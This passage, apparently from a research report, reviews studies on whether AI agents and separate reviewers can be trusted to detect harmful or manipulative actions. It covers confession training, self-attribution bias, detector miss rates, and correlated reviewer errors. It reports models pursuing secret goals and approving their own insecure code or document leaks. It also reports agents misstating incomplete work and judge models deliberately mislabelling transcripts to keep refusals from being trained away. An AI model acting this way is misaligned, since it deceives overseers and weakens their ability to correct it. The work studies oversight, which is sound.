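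In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested models that did have a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it long tasks with a goal it was ordered to keep secret. In one task, it acted as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address.

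Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it almost always admitted it, and it rarely claimed to have one when it did not. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task.

How the questions were asked still mattered after training. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking open ones worked best, while starting with a free-form question led to more denials. Asking whether the model had caused harm worked less well than asking about a hidden goal.

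The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed its hidden goals about as often as before. It also obeyed system instructions less often when they conflicted with the user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). This may partly explain the confessions, since admitting the goal meant disobeying a system instruction. The model could read its hidden goals in the prompt, but Li and colleagues warn that a model could acquire a goal in training without being able to describe it.

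*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids these side effects by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of added weights, which are switched off during the model's normal work. Training the reporter to be more suspicious therefore cannot change how the model treats users.

Honesty training does not necessarily make a model's ordinary reports honest. According to Smyth and colleagues, after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the file reviews they left incomplete. The researchers read only the normal reports and did not ask for confessions, so this result does not test the newer confession method.

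A confession also covers only the standards that the model applies. Barak and colleagues accept that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. If the insurance company had told its agent to sell to everyone, the agent could truthfully report that it had followed that instruction. It would mention that it had pressured the retired woman only if it also applied an unwritten standard against exploiting her grief.

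## How much does a model miss when it grades its own actions?

A model judges its own action less accurately in the conversation where it took the action than in a new one. In one coding experiment, the chance that it ranked faulty code above working code rose from about 1% in a new conversation to around 10% in the original one. The evidence comes mainly from code, leaked documents and scams. No published study appears to have tested how well a model grades its own manipulation of a person.

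Developers already rely on models to grade their own actions. A coding agent may review its own change before submitting it, and an assistant may decide whether its next action is safe. The insurance company could ask its agent to rate each message for undue pressure from 0 to 10 and hold back anything that scores above 5. This protects the retired woman only if the agent scores its worst messages above 5.

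### One action in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. Each turn in a conversation is marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns are the model's own.

In the baseline format, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rates it as someone else's work. In the previous-turn format, the action is in the assistant's last turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the action more favourably in the previous-turn or same-turn format than in the baseline.

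Khullar and colleagues also varied who had produced the action, sometimes having the model rate its own work and sometimes putting another model's or a person's work in the same place. If the previous-turn format simply made models rate more generously, they would rate others' work just as generously as their own.

Two of the main tasks involved code. In one, the models fixed real software bugs, and automated tests established which fixes worked. In the other, the experimenters planted instructions to do something insecure in the code's comments. They kept only the fixes in which the model had obeyed, so every one contained a security flaw. Two more tasks involved using a computer. In one, the models rated 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In the other, they rated their own conduct in the fictional office from Anthropic's blackmail study, where an assistant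 can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

### Ratings of faulty code

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working code from faulty code with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores above a randomly chosen bad one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The table shows the results for code that GPT-5 wrote:

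| Where the code appeared | GPT-5 rating its own code | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that GPT-5 misranked about 11 pairs in 100 instead of one. GPT-5 could recognise the faulty code, since it did so almost perfectly in a new conversation.

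The bias also raised the ratings of faulty code more than those of working code, which made the ranking less accurate. A developer can't fully correct for this with a stricter cutoff, as they could if every rating had risen by the same amount and the ranking had stayed the same.

For one approval decision in the task with planted comments, the bias made models five times as likely to approve an insecure change when they judged it as their own earlier work. That ratio doesn't show how often models approved insecure changes, because a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

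The most extreme reversals came from the fictional office. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Any cutoff would have let that disclosure through. Models sometimes judged their own actions more harshly, but Khullar and colleagues found this five to ten times less often than the reverse. Every model showed the bias in at least one task, though not in all of them.

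Models can also grade inaccurately in a new conversation. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed software changes that were harder to judge. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct changes. The baseline of 0.99 therefore reflects an easy task as well as the use of a new conversation. On a hard task, accuracy may be much lower to begin with, so self-attribution bias could reduce it by less.

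### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues found that a model's ratings of insecure code shifted much more when it had actually written the code earlier in the conversation than when it was only told the code was its own. To test the effect of stated authorship, they put identical code in new conversations and changed only the named author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale.

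When the user's message only states who wrote the code, the model has done nothing in the conversation that a harsh rating would contradict. In the other two formats, the model is continuing a transcript in which it has just offered this code as a solution. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the earlier action works like a commitment, because developers train models to behave as coherent agents. This is plausible, but nobody has traced the mechanism inside a model.

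When another model's code appeared in the assistant's turn, the bias was usually much weaker and often vanished. The model must therefore be responding not only to the text's position but also to something that marks the text as its own, such as its style or its way of solving the problem. In the written scam scenarios, however, placing the actions in the assistant's turn changed some ratings considerably, even though none of the models had produced those actions.

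Newer models do respond to labels in some tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated the selections on a 7-point scale. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by an average of 0.43 points, whichever model had made it. All ten models showed this effect.

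The two results conflict less than they appear to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 7-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Labels seem to have a small effect that is easier to detect when the question has no correct answer. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered the feasibility score.

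Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic asked its own models to grade the safety of another agent's conduct and told them the agent was either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told the agent was Claude, especially after a reminder that Haiku itself is Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the label changed scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The small effect on the Opus models is reassuring about labels, but the test is weak evidence about self-attribution bias because none of the models was grading something it had just done.

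Self-attribution bias can look like collusion, in which a model deliberately protects itself or its copies from oversight. But Khullar and colleagues found the bias in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. If an agent approves its own harmful message, investigators therefore have a reason to stop relying on its approval, but little evidence that it meant to hide anything.

### Longer reasoning

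Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested this on only one model and one task, but the bias also appeared in other reasoning models.

More reasoning helps when a model has made a mistake it can find by checking. It may not help if the model already views its action favourably, since it can use the extra reasoning to defend that view. For example, the research model in Anthropic's hacking investigation reasoned at length about whether the internet was real and still got it wrong. In some of Khullar and colleagues' runs, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest that the added text may make the action seem less like the model's own, so the improvement would come from the length of the text rather than better reasoning.

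### Why ready-made tests overstate reliability

Developers usually test a monitor, a model that checks actions for problems, on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. That test leaves out the condition that produces most of the bias, which is a model grading what it has just written. In the table above, a developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 on another model's code in the same-turn format would have measured an AUROC of 0.99. GPT-5 scored 0.89 on its own code in that format. Some of the gap could reflect a difference between the two models, but GPT-5 also scored 0.99 on its own code in a new conversation, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 was simply the weaker judge.

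The insurance company could make the same mistake. Suppose it tests its agent on old messages from human salespeople, and the agent scores the manipulative ones 8 for undue pressure on average and the honest ones 2 (all figures here are invented). Blocking messages that score above 5 would then seem safe. But if the agent scores its own manipulative messages 4 on average, most of them will reach customers, and the company could not have predicted this from the test.

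Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new conversation for grading. But a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler to build, and it is cheaper to run because the software can reuse the computation it has already done on the transcript. In OpenAI's confessions, a model also assesses an answer in the conversation that produced it, so the same bias could affect them. Khullar and colleagues did not test a model with confession training.

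In one experiment, a model was hardly any better at finding errors in its own work when it started a new session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that a model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, had written. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the original session or in a new one. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

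This is weaker evidence against the bias than it seems. The errors were planted, so the model was not defending its own mistakes, and it had to list defects rather than decide whether the work was acceptable. Song also notes that the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request, and that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output to check. Still, the result suggests that a new session adds little when the model is poor at finding the errors.

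### Preferring one's own work

Self-preference is the tendency to favour one's own work over someone else's. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that leading models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and that models with stronger recognition had a stronger preference. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, increased both.

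Self-preference differs from self-attribution bias in that it compares two different pieces of work. A model that chooses its own summary over a rival's may be biased, or its summary may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes the early tests for this ambiguity, since a strong model could correctly prefer its own answers every time it faced a much weaker one. Chae and colleagues report that this paper attributes about 90% of the measured self-preference to judges' difficulty assessing the answers at all.

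In Chae and colleagues' experiment, before the researchers added any labels, seven of the ten models gave their own story selections higher average scores than they gave other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for others', but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

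Other recent results are mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over that of other models. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs even when they scored against a fixed list of criteria, and more strongly when they recognised the outputs as their own. Recognition may explain some of the disagreement, since a model has much less to recognise in a list of story ingredients than in a page of its own code.

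The dispute over self-preference does not rule out self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action. So a model with no general preference for its own work could still approve a harmful action it has just taken.

### Failing to correct one's own errors

A third body of research concerns whether models repair their mistakes. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that when models rechecked their reasoning without outside feedback, their answers often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. This finding did not establish whether the models could not recognise their errors or could recognise them but did not correct them.

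*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The paper defines the "blind spot" as 1 − *I*/*E*, where *E* is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message, and *I* is the share when the error is in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training.

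The blind spot seems to come largely from training. Tsui found that ordinary training examples almost never show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake, while examples of step-by-step reasoning show this constantly. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a blind spot of 97% on a set of maths problems. After training on 5,306 reasoning examples, it recovered from 55.6% of the user's errors and 36.3% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without further training.

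Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. But Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. A likely explanation is that reasoning training teaches a model to backtrack while solving a problem, which is a different task from judging whether a finished action was acceptable. Good self-correction on maths problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can grade its own actions.

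The 64.5% figure is also not the share of mistakes that models miss in ordinary use, because the experimenter inserted the errors. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest in any setting.

A model can also correct an error without mentioning it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. The models often reached the right answer but never named the mistake. They explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was repeated in a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The rejection rate rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the rise was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the claim in its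 own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when it was repeated as a memory.

Part of that rise may come from repeating the claim, which the baseline did not do. Chen and colleagues examined this with one model and found that setting the claim apart from the surrounding text helped, and the new source label helped further. For someone supervising an agent, silent correction is better than none, but it leaves no record that anything went wrong.

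A model may get stuck on a wrong answer even when the answer isn't presented as its own. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a note giving the correct answer fixed 80% of one model's wrong answers. When the prompt first repeated the model's wrong solution, the note fixed only 23%, whether the prompt attributed that solution to the model or to another participant. Some of a model's apparent bias toward its own work may therefore come from having any worked solution in the prompt. This cannot fully explain Khullar and colleagues' results, because their baseline contained the same code.

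Asking a model to review its own draft can also help one model and harm another, as *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The paper's most plausible explanation is that the two models check their work to different degrees on the first attempt, which leaves more for a review to find in one model's drafts than in the other's.

### The missing test on manipulation

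The closest research on manipulation uses a separate judge. Yue and colleagues did not ask the models in CogManip to score themselves. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples of manipulative cues, but matched people on only 57.3% of examples chosen to be difficult. So even a grader that took no part in the conversation was much less reliable on borderline manipulation.

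There are reasons to expect self-attribution bias to be at least as large for manipulation as for code. Telling sympathy from pressure takes more judgement than checking whether code passes its tests, so a grader has more room to be lenient. The bias also raised the ratings of bad code most. However, safety training may have made models more alert to manipulation than to bugs, and nobody knows whether the bias grows or fades over a long conversation. Khullar and colleagues studied short, simple exchanges, not agents that work over many turns.

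Manipulation is also harder to grade in a new conversation than insecure code, because a security flaw is visible in the code itself. If the insurance agent writes that it was sorry to hear about the woman's brother, the sentence may be kind or may be the first step in a plan to make her feel guilty. The evidence is in the agent's reasoning and later messages. Grading the message alone in a new conversation would remove the agent's commitment to it, but could also remove the only evidence of manipulation. A fair test would have to include the full transcript and reasoning in the new conversation, and compare the grades from both conversations with those of people who had read the same material.

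## Is a separate reviewer more reliable than the agent itself?

A separate reviewer is usually the better choice because it isn't judging its own earlier actions, and so avoids self-attribution bias. But models that review other models' conversations still miss a lot of manipulation, and some give false labels when they object to how the labels will be used. The evidence that a separate reviewer is better at judging manipulation is also indirect, because no study appears to have compared its verdicts with the agent's own.

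### How much manipulation do detectors miss?

Pi and colleagues used a language model to detect manipulation in their conversations between AI assistants and simulated users. The detector first summarised what each speaker seemed to want, then used the summary and the conversation to decide whether the assistant was manipulative. It missed 73% of the harmful assistants when it had to answer yes or no, and 20% when it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set a cutoff of 2.

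The lower cutoff produced more false alarms. In the full results, the yes-or-no version wrongly flagged 15 of about 6,520 conversations with helpful assistants (0.2%) and the score wrongly flagged 129 (2%), although the paper's abstract mentions zero false positives. Of those 129, 60 were conversations about whether to report unethical behaviour at work, where an honest warning about retaliation can look like manipulation.

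The score did better than the yes-or-no question because it reflected mild suspicion, which a yes-or-no answer discards. But Pi and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on these same conversations, so this cutoff would probably miss more than 20% of new ones. Assistants that planned their approach manipulated most effectively but got lower manipulation scores than those that didn't plan, so the detector was more likely to miss them.

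The problem persists with newer models. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models judge responses for hidden influence. Half of the responses contained one of ten kinds, including emotional manipulation, false authority and covert advertising, and the judges did not know which kind to look for.

| Judge | Hidden influence missed | Harmless responses flagged |
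|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% |

GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, but the main difference was that it raised fewer false alarms and missed more cases. Claude Opus 4 missed almost nothing because it flagged most of what it read. These results may overstate how reliable reviewers are, since the researchers made the influence overt and limited each exchange to a single reply. Some of the ten kinds of influence, such as recommending insecure code, are also not manipulation in the usual sense.

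The judges did better when the prompt described the specific kind of influence. o3's miss rate fell from 52% to 22%, though its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 10%. The insurance company would therefore do better to ask the judge whether a message uses a customer's bereavement to sell a policy than whether it is manipulative. But this only works for tactics that the company has thought of.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), is closer to the insurance case. It covers company website assistants with a sales goal hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentions that money is extremely tight. An assistant told to promote the voucher gives her shortage of money as the reason to take it. The detector has to distinguish pitches that exploit something the customer disclosed, as this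 one does, from ordinary sales pitches.

General-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62% accuracy on this task, where guessing would score 50%. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because the same two language models labelled both the training and test examples, and the smaller models could have learned those labelling patterns. But the labels matched human judgment on 96% of the replies on which two human annotators agreed.

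The trained detectors made more mistakes with vulnerable customers. Among replies written by open-source models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pitches to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, such as anxiety or lack of money, compared with 8% to 16% for customers who had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting someone and exploiting their distress use many of the same words. The detectors also did worse when a type of vulnerability was missing from their training, and the study's four types did not include bereavement.

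Specialised detectors have also been better than general-purpose judges at finding false reports of success. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), simple classifiers found four to eight times as many as the best language-model judge did for the same amount of human review.

### Judges with a stake in the result

A judge can also recognise the right answer and give a different one. Lynch and colleagues tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. It objected to experiments meant to distress AI models in 10 of them and to mass surveillance in the other eight. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant" every time.

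In the main condition, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way. A truthful label would therefore help to remove conduct that the judge might approve of. In the reversed condition, developers would train against transcripts labelled compliant instead. Claude Mythos Preview judged the transcripts 90 times in each condition:

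| Condition | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| Truthful label would train the refusals away | 85.6% |
| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| Consequence reversed | 16.7% |
| Original consequence, stricter definition | 6.7% |
| Original consequence, option to decline | 4.4% |

The transcripts and the correct label were the same in the first three rows, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference between those rows. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels changed even more, falling from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. In one response, Mythos Preview reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered what that label would teach future models, and answered "compliant".

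When no consequence was stated, the wrong labels seem to have come mainly from a vague question. Judges treated a refusal as obedience to some higher instruction or safety rule. The stricter definition ruled out this reading by counting any refusal or delay as non-compliance, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview then gave far fewer wrong labels, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose, and was correct in only about 18%. With the same definition, Opus 4.8 was correct in 92.2% of calls.

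Lynch and colleagues tested the option to decline with the original, looser definition. It also replaced most wrong labels with abstentions, but none of the Claude judges chose the correct label, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong one in 26.7% of calls. An abstention is much better than a false label because the developer can see that someone else needs to judge the case.

The same thing happened with models that had run the whole audit themselves. In 10 runs each with the original consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled every transcript, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled seven, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. With the consequence reversed, the three models mislabelled no transcripts in 30 runs.

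Judges from other companies also made fewer errors in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. This is not a fair ranking of companies, because every transcript shows a Claude model refusing for reasons that Claude models tend to treat as important, and Lynch and colleagues did not search equally hard for conduct that GPT or Gemini models would tend to protect. They also labelled the transcripts themselves and accept that a few labels could reasonably be different, but disputable labels cannot explain why a judge changes its answer when only the consequence changes.

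Leniency is not always this purposeful. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three judges became more lenient towards unsafe responses when told that their verdict could lead to a model's retraining or shutdown. They also tended to be more lenient when told that their verdict could lead to the model's release, although the researchers had expected this to make them stricter. The judges may have been reacting to high stakes of any kind. Whatever the cause, developers have good reason not to tell a judge how its verdict will be used, although the judge may still infer this.

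This problem probably matters more when an agent manipulates someone for a cause the judge shares, as Atlas arguably did when it coached a junior researcher to expose a misleading safety claim. A judge has little reason to protect the insurance company's agent, which sells useless policies.

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer that reads its reasoning trace. In the Python package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it saw the trace, but about 50% when it did not.

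### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It passes the other 931 harmless actions, along with any harmful ones it misses. The table compares a reviewer that catches 80% of harmful actions with one that catches 40%, and then repeats the calculation for an agent that does harm ten times as often (all figures are invented):

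| Harmful actions in 1,000 | Share caught | Harmful actions passed | All actions passed | Harmful share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 4 | 935 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 40% | 12 | 943 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 800 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 40% | 120 | 880 | 13.6% |

In the first two rows, both reviewers look reliable largely because 98% of the actions were harmless before review. About 99% or more of the actions they pass are harmless, but the weaker reviewer lets through three times as many harmful ones, a difference that is clear only from the miss rates. The last two rows show that a reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that an action is harmless when the agent is more likely to do harm, for example because somebody assigned it a harmful goal.

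If a reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by *m*/(1 − *f*). For the stronger reviewer, this factor is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so its approval cuts the odds to roughly a fifth. For the weaker one, it is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. For Pi and colleagues' yes-or-no detector, it is about 0.73, so the detector's approval is only weak evidence that an action is harmless. For their graded score, it is about 0.20.

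By this measure, approval from Claude Opus 4 would be the most informative, at 0.02/0.34, or about 0.06. But at the error rates Srivastav and colleagues measured, the model would also flag about 647 of the 980 harmless actions. Unless someone checked those, the agent could hardly do its job.

A reviewer's known error rates can also be used to correct an estimate of how often an agent does harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language-model judges of customer-transaction agents, recommends a standard formula for this. If the reviewer flags a share *q* of all actions, the true harmful share is (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*). In the example, the stronger reviewer flags 16 harmful and 49 harmless actions, so *q* is 6.5%, and the formula gives 0.015/0.75, or 2%. The weaker reviewer's figures also give 2%.

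When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can distort the corrected estimate. If the company believed that the stronger reviewer's false-alarm rate was 6% instead of 5%, it would estimate that only 0.7% of actions were harmful. Even a perfect correction would not identify the four harmful actions among those approved.

### When a second reviewer helps

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches something the first one missed. If two reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

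*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to measure how often two models accept the same false claim. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases are hard for both models.

In the example with 20 harmful actions, suppose the company adds a second reviewer that also catches 80%. If the two reviewers make independent errors, they both miss 4% of the harmful actions, which is fewer than one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they both miss about 10%, or two actions. If they make identical errors, they both miss four, the same number as one reviewer alone.

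A much weaker reviewer can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats the first reviewer's mistakes. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of harmful actions but its errors are independent of the first's, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, or 2.4 actions on average. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either reviewer can block an action and their errors are independent, the number of harmless actions blocked rises from 49 to about 96.

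The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member.

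Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. The same problem would arise when judging borderline cases of manipulation.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a different way of reading the models' activations. Under the formula, this can happen because a more independent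 partner may also be less accurate.

These studies tested factual claims and short texts, so reviewers' errors about manipulation could be more or less correlated. A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both reviewers about a claim and its opposite. If both agree that a message exploits the customer's grief and also agree that it does not, both have made a mistake. But this check misses errors when both reviewers consistently give the same wrong answer.

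The most useful second check may be a fixed rule rather than a language model. The insurance company could automatically hold any life insurance sale to a customer with no dependants on record. This rule would miss most kinds of manipulation, but a sympathetic tone would not affect its result.

### What each verdict can support

If the insurance agent admits to pressuring the woman, the company has good reason to stop the sale and check the log, but no reason to expect the agent to behave better with the next customer. A denial is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

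The company should put the least trust in an agent's approval of its own message when that approval comes from the original conversation, and should treat a message with no other approval as unreviewed. An agent's objection to its own message is more informative, because models judge their own actions too harshly much less often than too leniently. Self-grading can therefore be an easy way to block some messages, but a passing grade is not a reason to send one.

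Having the same model grade the work in a new conversation is a reasonable way to screen for faults that are visible in the material it receives. For manipulation, that material has to include what the customer said. Jiang and colleagues showed this by reversing what the customer disclosed, for instance from having very little money to having plenty, while keeping the assistant's reply the same. On 4,226 replies that were exploitative in only one of the two versions, a detector that saw only the reply did no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message was 96.1% accurate. Even in a new conversation, the model still has the same knowledge gaps and biases.

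Another model's approval can support letting routine messages through if somebody has measured that model's miss rate on similar conversations. Without that figure, nobody knows how much the approval lowers the risk. Running the review both with and without the agent's reasoning trace is also worthwhile. Mythos 5's trace misled a monitor, but the same monitor would probably have missed the incident with Anthropic's internal research model if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

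Human review is the best available standard for whether a message puts unfair pressure on someone, but human reviewers also need the right information. When assistants had instructions to hide their sales goal, the two annotators in Jiang and colleagues' study judged from the conversation whether such a goal existed. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, not far above chance. Someone with access to the assistant's instructions could have checked them for the goal. Similarly, the person who caught Mythos 5's malicious code could inspect the code itself. At the insurance company, a human reviewer needs the agent's instructions and the customer's record as well as the chat.
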